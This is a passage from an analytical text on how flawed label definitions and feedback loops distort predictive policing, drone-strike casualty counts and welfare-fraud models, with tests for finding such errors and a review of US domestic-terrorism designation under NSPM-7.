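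### How a small difference can run away

In the two-group example, the false difference persists but doesn't grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows when such a difference grows.

In a simplified model of policing, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, and the crime records are an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

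If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from the beta distribution Beta(r, b), where r and b are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with the 45 northern and 5 southern overpayments, there is about a 96% chance that the north's share will settle between 80% and 97%, although the correct share is 50%. More years of data won't correct this, because the officer keeps collecting them in the same lopsided way.

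Unequal rates have a larger effect. If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, he will eventually spend practically all his time in the second, although patrols in proportion to crime would send him there only 52% of the time. This happens because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each new ball makes another visit more likely.

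But police also hear about crimes from residents, who can phone whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose discovered crimes get a weight of w in the records and reported crimes a weight of 1 − w, and the neighbourhoods have crime rates a and b. Ensign and colleagues showed that the long-run share x of visits to the first neighbourhood then satisfies

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0

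As long as w is below 1, exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1. With a at 11% and b at 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on crimes that police discover | Long-run share of visits to the 11% neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 6% | 52.5% |
| 0% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reported crimes weaken the loop but can't remove it. The table shows how much these reports can weaken it when crime rates are similar, provided residents report crimes at the true rate. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. The loop may therefore be weak for burglary. Most threat categories are probably closer to the top of the table, because drug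 use, benefit fraud and links to a militant group seldom have a victim who phones the police, so officials find most of these cases by looking for them.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a repair. Police who spend 90% of their time in one area would discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the two-group example, this leaves 4.5 cases on each side, which is correct. The agency has to know how likely it was to look in each place. The repair also assumes that officers who look find crimes at the true rate, so it would not correct the error when an officer records a tattoo as gang activity.

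Feedback loops can also escalate in systems that learn only from the people they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one of two kinds of people, and everyone it accepts turns out well. The new data then contain no bad outcomes, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. The paper concludes that this kind of retraining can leave a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

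### What happens with data from real cities

Lum and Isaac had already found a feedback loop in 2016, when they simulated drug policing in Oakland, California. They used PredPol, a commercial program that treats each crime as making others nearby more likely, somewhat as earthquakes lead to aftershocks. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, even where this didn't match the researchers' estimates of drug use from public health data.

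Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. One neighbourhood started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, although estimated drug use justified sending only 61% of patrols to the first. When the model counted only crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first neighbourhood. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula gives that neighbourhood about 66% of patrols.

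*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of Baltimore to compare PredPol with traditional "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Semsar and colleagues ran both methods for 300 simulated days in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any. Both methods developed feedback loops, so an agency can't avoid the problem by switching from PredPol to hot spots policing. PredPol was generally more accurate and treated Black and White neighbourhoods more equally over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, the loop drew police towards White neighbourhoods. The study treated crimes in the police database as the true crimes, so it can't show how distorted that database already was.

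Semsar and colleagues also review evidence that victims' reports can help only to a limited extent. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people report less. In a real trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm immediately worsened racial disparities in arrests. But the analysts may have had similar biases, and the trial didn't examine the effects of years of retraining.

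### Counting the dead as combatants

A counting rule that fixes in advance how officials will record uncertain cases can distort the evidence in one round, while a feedback loop may need many. Under such a rule, Michigan's system treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud.

The US rule mentioned earlier, which reportedly counted all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them, had the same effect. The New York Times revealed it in May 2012, citing several administration officials. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, said the Bush administration was understood to have devised the method and President Obama had kept it. Some officials were worried enough to complain to the White House. The Intercept (2014) repeats one official's objection from the Times report: "They count the corpses and they're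 not really sure who they are."

Such a rule makes almost any way of choosing targets look better. Let v be the share of the dead who are women, children or older men, and n the share who are men of military age but not fighters. For simplicity, suppose no one in the first group is a fighter. The true share of non-fighters is v + n. If evidence later clears a fraction c of the second group, the recorded share is v + cn, which is lower than the true share unless everyone in that group is cleared.

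Suppose each of three methods kills 100 people, and evidence later clears one in five of the innocent men.

| Method | Fighters | Other men of military age | Women, children and older men | True share of non-fighters | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 5 | 15 | 20% | 16% |
| Loose | 40 | 45 | 15 | 60% | 24% |
| Almost random | 5 | 80 | 15 | 95% | 31% |

The almost random method looks about twice as bad as the careful one in the records, but it is actually nearly five times as bad. If no evidence ever cleared anyone, all three methods would have a recorded share of 15%. An army that fires only when no women or children are nearby spares many lives, but under this rule it will also record hardly any mistakes, even if most of the men it kills are farmers.

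The Times linked the rule to a June 2011 claim by Obama's adviser John Brennan that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. An official also told the newspaper that the number of civilians killed by drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits". ProPublica noted that independent counts ranged from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high triple digits with countries such as Yemen and Somalia included.

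### What officials said about the rule

The White House declined to answer ProPublica on the record. An anonymous official said the Times report was "not wrong" about men in a house where the government knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack. The government assumed all of them were involved, he said, because such groups would not let in anyone they didn't trust. Jay Carney, the White House press secretary, said President Obama took extraordinary measures to avoid civilian casualties. According to VOA (2012), Carney also said Obama's actions were "lawful and consistent" with American values.

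The anonymous official's argument is reasonable for a bomb workshop, though a cook or a teenage son might live there too. But it depends on separate evidence about what was going on in the house. The rule the Times described covered a whole strike zone, and signature strikes often began with much weaker evidence than that.

ODNI directly denied this four years later. A footnote in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) states that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not consider everyone near a target a combatant. ODNI counted 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and reported that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these figures, non-combatants made up between 2% and 5% of the dead. Outside organisations estimated from just over 200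 to just over 900 non-combatant deaths. If ODNI's total for all deaths is about right, the non-combatant share would then be between 7% and 37%.

ODNI said its non-combatant figure included people for whom it had "an insufficient basis" to judge that they were combatants. This is the opposite of the reported 2012 rule, because a man whose status was unknown would count as a non-combatant. The government may have changed its practice, or the Times's sources may have described the earlier one too broadly. The two accounts could also differ less than they seem to, since ODNI didn't explain how much evidence was sufficient. It listed factors analysts might consider, such as whether someone gave orders within the group, but released no individual cases.

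ODNI attributed the gap between its figures and the outside ones partly to secret intelligence and partly to militants' propaganda in local media. Both are plausible, since reporters in remote areas can be misled and an intercepted call may identify a fighter whom his neighbours describe as a shopkeeper. But readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from better information and how much from a different standard of proof. The following year's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeated the footnote and reported no discrepancies with credible outside accounts of the 2016 strikes.

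### Why a lack of complaints proves little

An agency might cite the small number of complaints as evidence that it makes few mistakes. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the people affected know what happened to them.

Suppose one agency wrongly classifies 1,000 people and tells none of them. Twenty find out anyway and half of those complain, so it receives 10 complaints. A second agency wrongly classifies 100 people and tells them all. Half complain, so it receives 50. The first agency receives a fifth as many complaints as the second even though it made ten times as many mistakes.

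People killed in a strike can't complain, and their families may not know whom to approach. The report *Out of the Shadows* found that the US government often failed to acknowledge or explain its strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. A father in Yemen might be unable to find out which country killed his son, let alone that an analyst had recorded his son as a combatant.

Even people who know that an agency has investigated them may not know why it chose them. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who were receiving grants they weren't entitled to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes its three criteria, which gave higher scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. The profile led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration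 background. This went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected over 350,000 students.

Some students went to court when DUO demanded money back. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, they won one in four cases, and students with a migration background were involved in 98% of them. A student who won could prove that an inspector had been wrong about where she lived, but she couldn't tell from her own file that the profile kept sending inspectors to students like her. The education minister eventually dropped the profile and had DUO choose students at random.

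## Tests that can find an error in the definition

Random checks like those DUO adopted are one of five ways to compare a category with its purpose. The others are to write hard cases in advance, retrain the model under rival definitions, study successful appeals, and have reviewers re-examine a sample of files. The easiest takes an afternoon, while the most laborious can require thousands of new investigations.

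### A checklist for the label

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists five sources of "target variable bias", its term for systematic differences between the outcome decision-makers care about and the outcome in the data. A team can go through the list before choosing a test.

| Source of bias | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Does the label record something other than what we care about? | The payroll includes teachers as well as fighters |
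| Intervention effects | Did an earlier decision change the outcome? | Police warn a man, he gives up his plan, and his file says "no" |
| Selective labels | Do we learn the outcome only after one of the possible decisions? | Nobody learns what a refused traveller would have done |
| Selection bias | Did officials pick some kinds of people more often than others? | Inspectors mostly visited the north of the city |
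| Confounding | Did something missing from the data affect both the decision and the outcome? | An officer detains a man because he is drunk and angry, which also makes him more dangerous |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone sees it. The top row covers both record errors and definition errors. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also distinguishes between the two.

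### Hard cases written in advance

A small group can test a rule before anyone uses it. They write 10 or 20 short descriptions of people and agree on which of them the system is meant to find. Some must describe people who clearly fall outside the category. Someone then applies the rule to each description and compares the results with the group's answers. The ministry's two-indicator rule would fail this test within minutes, because it includes the reporter and leaves out the lone bomb-maker.

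This test can reveal kinds of people that a definition wrongly includes or excludes, but not how many there are. Its results depend on who writes the cases. A lawyer who has just drafted a rule will tend to think of people it handles well, whereas an editor with staff in the border district would immediately think of the reporter. The group also has to decide the right answer for each case before seeing how the rule classifies it. Ahmed and Abbas's software passed its tests partly because one expected answer was based on the faulty rule.

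A description can also include facts missing from the real data. The group may agree that reporters fall outside the category, but if the ministry's table has no field for occupation, nobody can write that exception into the rule.

At least two of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed for their study of target variables did something similar with real records. They looked for cases that a label had put in the wrong class, which the researchers call "poking holes in label definitions". They needed experts in the field to judge whether a case belonged in the class.

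The "Oracle Test", which *Ground(less) Truth* credits to Chouldechova and colleagues, takes even less work. A team imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still worry them. A model that predicted the payroll label perfectly would flag 3,000 civil servants, so the army's engineers could find the problem before they trained a model.

### Retraining under rival definitions

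A team that can't agree on a definition can train one model for each plausible definition and count the people whose treatment depends on which one is used. The benefits office has enough inspectors for 100 visits. It could define its target as an overpayment above €200, as two overpayments in three years, or as an overpayment with contradictory statements on file. If 45 of the 100 people selected under the first definition are also selected under both of the others, the remaining 55 would have avoided a visit under at least one of the other definitions.

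*Multi-Target Multiplicity* formalizes this count. It calls a person "flippable" if a competing model would reverse the decision about them, and measures the share of selected people who are flippable. Every model has to select the same number of people, so that results don't differ merely because one model selects more. In a health-care dataset, changing the target could affect who was selected considerably more than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target. The method can also calculate the lowest and highest possible selection rates for a particular group.

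The count measures how much the choice of definition matters, but it can't show which definition is right. It also can't reveal a fault that all the definitions share. For example, none of the benefits office's three definitions requires evidence of intent, so an honest claimant who often makes mistakes could be on every list.

*Ground(less) Truth* recommends a related check called outcome cross-validation. A team trains a model on one outcome, then tests it on others that experts consider reasonable stand-ins for the same goal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests checking whether conclusions about a court's risk tool hold for both rearrest and failure to appear in court. Agreement is less convincing when the outcomes share a weakness, as rearrest and reconviction do, because both depend on the police catching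 someone.

### How wrong would the labels have to be?

Liu and colleagues also recommend *sensitivity analysis*, which means recalculating a result under different assumptions about how the label relates to the truth. They cite the method that Fogliato and colleagues applied to COMPAS. Let α be the share of all defendants who reoffended without being caught. Let p₁₁ be the share whom the tool rated high-risk and the police rearrested, and p₀₁ the share whom it rated high-risk and the police didn't rearrest. Then, if there are no false arrests:

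p₁₁ / (p₁₁ + p₀₁) ≤ true precision ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₁₁ + p₀₁)

The left side is the measured precision, which equals the true precision if the tool gave low scores to everyone who escaped arrest. If it gave them all high scores, the true precision equals the right side. An analyst can raise α step by step to see how many hidden offenders would overturn a conclusion.

The army has the opposite problem, because its labels include people who don't belong. Its first model flagged 3,600 of the 4,000 people on the payroll and 400 people who weren't on it. The model missed only 400 people on the payroll, so if 3,000 people on the payroll don't fight, it must have flagged between 2,600 and 3,000 of them. That leaves 600 to 1,000 fighters among the 4,000 people flagged, a precision of 15% to 25%. The true figure in the example was 22.5%.

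The army doesn't know how many people on the payroll are civilians, but it can calculate that at least half the people flagged will be fighters as long as that number is no more than 1,600. An officer who knows that the group runs schools and waterworks for a million people can probably judge whether it employs more than 1,600 civilians. Sensitivity analysis can't supply the missing number, but it can give the data team a specific question that someone outside the team may be able to answer.

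### Appeals and removals

An agency that corrects its decisions already has files on people whom it wrongly classified. An analyst can sort these by cause. Suppose a benefits office reversed 200 findings of fraud last year:

| Reason for reversal | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong person, or out-of-date record | 110 |
| Caseworker misapplied the rule | 30 |
| Caseworker applied the rule correctly, but the claimant hadn't deceived anyone | 60 |

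The last row suggests an error in the definition. If 45 of those 60 people had irregular wages, the office also knows which part of the rule to examine. Removals that nobody appealed can help in the same way if the agency recorded why it removed each person.

The number of appeals, like the number of complaints, is a poor measure of how common an error is. The analysis also fails if appeal judges ask only whether officials followed the rule. The army's civil servants would lose such an appeal because they are on the payroll.

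### Blind relabelling

To measure how often a definition is wrong, the army could draw 400 names at random from the 4,000 people its first model flagged. It would give their files to reviewers who know that the purpose is to find fighters but can't see the scores or the payroll labels. It should also mix in files of unflagged people, which don't count towards the 400, so that the reviewers can't assume every file belongs to a suspect.

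Say they conclude that 300 of the 400 are not fighters. The estimated share of flagged people outside the intended class is then 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. The army can therefore expect that roughly 71% to 79% of the people flagged aren't fighters, even though the model's measured precision is 90%. A higher test score wouldn't change this estimate. A sample of only 100 files would have a margin of about 8 points, which is still precise enough to expose such a poor definition.

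Comparing the reviewers' answers with the labels can separate model errors from other errors. If 260 of the 300 have the label "yes", the model matched the label in those cases, so the fault lies in the definition or the records. A clerk can check the 260 names against the payroll to find out which. The other 40 are model errors.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If reviewers also mistake one in ten fighters for a civilian and one in ten civilians for a fighter, an observed share of 75% corresponds to a true share of about 81%. Reviewers should also be able to answer "can't tell". If they put 300 people outside the class and 60 inside it, and answer "can't tell" for 40, between 75% and 85% of the sample is outside it.

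The test fails if reviewers apply the payroll rule out of habit, much as the staff who checked Lavender's results apparently looked for affiliation with Hamas rather than participation in fighting. *Ground(less) Truth* also notes that human labels can vary considerably depending on who writes them and how the instructions are worded.

### Random audits that include unflagged people

An agency that reviews only the people its system flagged can't find those the system missed. It also has to investigate a random sample of the people the system didn't flag, as DWP does when it samples benefit claims for its annual statistics.

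Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims. Investigators check 200 of the flagged claims at random and find fraud in 50, which suggests about 250 fraudulent claims among the 1,000. They also check 400 of the 9,000 unflagged claims and find fraud in 8, or 2%, which suggests another 180. The model's estimated recall for actual fraud is therefore 250 out of 430, or 58%. This estimate is uncertain because 8 cases in 400 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Even if the figure of 250 is exact, recall could be as low as 42% or as high as 76%.

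For rare threats, the uncertainty can be larger than the whole threat group. The army's first model missed 100 fighters among the 996,000 people it did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 of those people would probably include no fighters. When a random sample of n people contains no members of a category, the 95% upper limit on that category's share is about 3/n. The army could conclude only that the model had missed fewer than about 3,000 fighters, although the group has only 1,000 in total.

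An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling heavily from the groups that its experts think the definition misses, then weighting the results to match the population. This works only if the experts pick the right groups. It also means checking people whom nobody had a reason to suspect. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting better data in this way can mean extra surveillance, which raises problems of privacy and consent.

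### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model unusually thoroughly and let outsiders examine it. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to screen new applications. Caseworkers had been reading each application and referring suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

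According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model was meant to find applications that might be unlawful, but its target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". An investigation could lead to a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct paperwork, so officials could reasonably disagree about which applications deserved one. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, found that the city had admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

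The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not nationality, gender or age. More than half the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### What the bias tests found

The city's first model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often than Dutch ones. Whether it treated them worse depends on the measure.

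| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row is worse for non-Dutch applicants and the third is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

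To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. Among the remaining applications, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, though the gap between parents and other applicants widened.

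The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It thought the threshold was probably too low.

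The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of the model's performance, reporting that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If they didn't, nobody can know how the old method would have done on those applications.

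### What the clients' council objected to

In March 2022, before the pilot, the Participation Council had advised the city to stop the project. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. It objected to risk factors such as age, to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and to processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications. The city removed age and some other variables but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal.

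The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If that is right, and the 7% whom caseworkers flagged were drawn from the same population, at least four in seven of those flagged were not committing fraud, even if the caseworkers caught every fraudster. On these figures, "investigation-worthy" was a much wider category than fraud.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, despite the bias its tests had found in their decisions.

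The model-level tests revealed unequal rates of wrongful flagging, detected the reversal in the pilot and pointed to a poor threshold. But they counted a flag as wrong only if an official later judged that the application hadn't been worth investigating. If officials were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some flags that led to needless investigations of those applicants would have counted as correct, and reweighting the data could not have revealed this.

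Before the pilot, staff re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. This was close to the relabelling test, except that the reviewers used the working category. The city could have asked them to judge whether each application was unlawful and to record missing paperwork separately. That would have tested the label, but not the council's objection that the whole exercise was disproportionate.

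### When reviewers can't know the answer either

Liu and colleagues distinguish targets that nobody can observe from those that people could measure with enough effort. Reviewers can often establish whether a man currently fights for an armed group, at least for a sample, but they cannot observe whether he will attack someone in three years, and secret membership may be almost as hard to establish. In these cases, reviewers have the same file as the clerk who wrote the label, and often the same training. Their answers are only a second opinion, so the 75% in the army's audit would no longer measure how many people fall outside the intended class. Relabelling cannot show how many future attackers a category leaves out.

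The agency can still test whether its reviewers agree. If two reviewers each answer "yes" at random in 10% of cases, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree in 90% of cases, they have gained 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, for a Cohen's kappa of 44%. A low kappa means the definition is too vague for people to apply consistently. A high kappa is less informative, because two reviewers who learned from the same manual can make the same mistakes.

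Running the system on excluded groups is a stronger test, because it doesn't require knowing who the attackers are. The ministry could get a list of 400 established reporters and run them through its system. If the system flags 20 of them, that is a rate of 5%, about 33 times the 0.15% rate for travellers in general. One or two of the reporters might conceivably be helping an attack, but it is very unlikely that 20 are. The ministry could repeat the test with aid workers, lawyers and academics who study the organisation.

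*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a more formal test of this kind. The analyst chooses at least one outcome that is a reasonable stand-in for the goal and one that the model must not be predicting. For the army, these could be "seen carrying a weapon at the front" and "works in a government office". The analyst calibrates the scores separately for each outcome, then tests whether the model's average error is larger for the forbidden outcome than for every permitted one. In a university admissions example, the algorithm passed this test for gender but not for race.

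Failing the test doesn't prove that the model is predicting the forbidden outcome, because the test can miss a real difference, for instance when there are too few cases. Passing it addresses only one possible error, which somebody must first have thought to test for. The people whom the hard cases put outside the category are a good place to start looking for such errors. Coston recommends that developers whose model fails re-examine how they formulated the problem, including whether the task is suitable for prediction at all.

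## Who has authority over the definition and what limits it

An analyst may discover that most of the "fighters" on the army's list are teachers and water engineers. She can report the problem, but she can't change the payroll rule unless somebody has given her the authority. Several kinds of people might have that authority.

| Decider | What they know best | Whom they answer to | Who can overrule them |
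|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What voters will accept | Voters | Courts, on constitutional grounds |
| President or minister | Intelligence briefings and political priorities | Voters and the legislature | The legislature, courts, or a successor |
| Operating agency | Real cases, and how staff apply the rule | Ministers | Ministers and courts |
| Vendor or data team | What the data contain and what a model can predict | The client | The client, if it notices |
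| AI developer | How people misuse its models | Owners, customers and regulators | Regulators, where a law applies |

Legislators have the best claim to define a threat category, but few of them have read a case file, and they may take years to amend a statute. A data team can spot a mismatch between the definition and the data in an afternoon, but it may also change the target for its own convenience, as happened at CarCorp. It would be sensible for legislators to name the intended class, the agency to choose the indicators, and the engineers to report when the data don't fit. In the United States, the executive branch does most of this alone for domestic terrorism.

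### A presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism

Congress has defined domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate the population, or to sway the government by coercion, mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. It has not created a procedure for designating domestic groups as terrorist organizations. Just Security's *How the Domestic Terrorist Label Endangers Rights and Drives Extremist Violence* explains that designating a foreign group requires a finding that the group meets set criteria, notice to Congress and publication, and that the group can challenge the designation in court.

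President Trump nevertheless signed an order titled *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (White House, 2025) on 22 September 2025. Antifa, short for anti-fascist, is a loose network of left-wing activists. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which local police work alongside federal agents, to investigate political violence and the people who organise or pay for it.

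Trump described this violence as the work of organised campaigns under the umbrella of "anti-fascism". The "common threads" he listed include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". He told the attorney general to identify "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" that such groups share, which suggests that motives could serve as indicators.

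The memorandum also names acts that the guidance must prioritize when they are "politically motivated terrorist acts". These include assault, threats of violence, trespass and "organized doxing" (publishing people's private details so that others will harass them). Trespass is rarely dangerous to human life, so an official who treats the examples as the definition will use a wider category than the one Congress wrote.

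### The list that the attorney general ordered

On 4 December 2025, then Attorney General Pam Bondi sent prosecutors and federal agencies an eight-page memo of instructions, *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (Bondi, 2025). Bloomberg Law obtained a copy and reported on it in *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025). In the memo, Bondi repeated the statutory definition and then described "certain Antifa-aligned extremists" who hold "extreme viewpoints on immigration, radical gender ideology, and anti-American sentiment" and are willing to use violence in support of those views.

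She ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism", with a first report within 30 days and then an update every 30 days. NSPM-7 had asked for groups whose members' activities *meet* the statutory definition. "May constitute" is an easier test to meet, and a group probably could not prove that its acts could never qualify.

Neither document specifies how many members must be involved. Suppose a protest movement has 10,000 members, and five of them burn down an immigration office while people are inside. Under the wording, an official could recommend the movement for designation because it has members who have engaged in domestic terrorism, even though 99.95% had nothing to do with the fire. An official could also decide that five people acting alone don't represent the movement.

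Bondi gave agencies 14 days to search their files for intelligence on Antifa and pass it to the FBI. She also ordered a bulletin on Antifa's structure and funding, and cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of leaders of domestic terrorist organisations. She ordered no matching search for material on white supremacists. As with the 900 inspections in the north of the city, searching only one side will tend to produce evidence mostly about that side, whatever the true distribution of violence.

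Neither document mentions machine learning, but the category could still affect the data used to train models. NSPM-7 instructs the Treasury to give banks guidance on reporting suspicious transactions linked to political violence. If banks investigate more customers because of that guidance and drop some of them, those decisions could become positive labels in the kind of money-laundering detection software described earlier. The engineers would see only that the bank had dropped the customer, not why.

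### The administration's reasons

The White House memorandum begins by listing attacks, including the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the killing of a health-care executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before he signed the memorandum. Trump also cited a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers compared with the same period a year earlier. He argued that police who treat such attacks as isolated will miss the people who organise and fund them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), a summary of the policy, likewise promises action against "all stages" of organised political violence.

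Investigators also have a legal reason to look at motives, because Congress's definition depends on whether an act appears intended to coerce people or influence policy. An investigator who ignored politics couldn't apply it. Bondi added a footnote saying that no investigation may be opened "based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects speech and association. The FBI has said something similar for years. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a critical briefing by Defending Rights & Dissent, quotes the bureau's position that it investigates violence, including by people who "hijack" legitimate protests.

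Supporters of the designation, such as O'Neil (2026) in *Trump Prosecutions Reveal True Nature of Antifa*, argue that the Justice Department's cases show that Antifa is a real group. A conviction can prove that particular people planned violence together, but it is weaker evidence of a national organisation with members and a chain of command, which the word "designation" suggests.

### The critics' case

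Thomas Brzozowski was the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism for ten years. In *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025), he accepts that the footnote is technically accurate but thinks it will change little, because officials respond to what their superiors fund, measure and ask about. An agent who has to send headquarters regular reports on Antifa will make time for Antifa cases, even if nobody tells him to drop a militia case. Brzozowski adds that a later president could use the same machinery against "populist militias" or Christian nationalists by changing the names on the list.

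His account sometimes goes further than the memo. He attributes the phrase "ideological indicia" to the memo, which doesn't contain it. He also describes lists of "Antifa aligned entities", whereas Bondi ordered a list of groups based on their acts. But she didn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, so his complaint that groups would have no redress seems fair.

Other critics object that the policy leaves out some threats. The Just Security article is testimony that a former senior Justice Department official prepared for a Senate hearing in May 2026. It cites the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism and attributed 328 of 429 extremist killings between 2015 and 2024 to the far right. Neither NSPM-7 nor the government's 2026 counterterrorism strategy mentions white supremacists, though the strategy does promise that operations will be "executed apolitically".

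The killings show that the category misses a large share of the violence it is meant to cover. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, made much the same objection in a letter to the Justice Department in January 2026. The killings don't settle what police should prioritise now, since left-wing attacks rose in 2025 and the league had to decide whom to count as far-right.

Opinions are also poor indicators, for the same reason that being 25 and male was a poor one in Yemen. Suppose 20 million adults hold some hostile view of capitalism, and 200 of them are preparing violence. Even if every attacker in the country held that view, its precision as an indicator would be 0.001%. The word "solely" in the footnote doesn't prevent this problem, because an agent can combine the opinion with one other weak sign, such as attending a protest that turned violent.

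### Designation without a statute

Researchers who have looked for a legal basis for designating domestic groups haven't found one. An extremism researcher at George Washington University told CBS News that he knew of no mechanism in US law for doing so, although the government could make Antifa a higher priority. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, agrees and adds that Antifa is a decentralised movement. If Congress passed a law allowing such designations, it might not survive in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated foreign groups, but expressly declined to suggest that Congress could extend that ban to domestic ones.

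Without a statute, a designation has few direct legal effects, but it can still guide officials who already have wide powers. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) acknowledge that NSPM-7 gives the government no new powers. They are more worried about how agencies combine existing powers and about the lack of fixed definitions. They say the government began classifying opponents of data centres as a threat in 2026, under the label "anti-technology extremists".

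At a House hearing on 11 February 2026, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon asked Bondi whether the list existed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Bondi Won't Say Who Is On DOJ's New List Of Domestic Terrorists* (2026), Bondi refused to answer yes or no but said, "I know Antifa is part of that," and wouldn't commit to giving Congress the list. The Intercept (2026) reported that the FBI also appeared to be investigating the New York branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, possibly in connection with NSPM-7.

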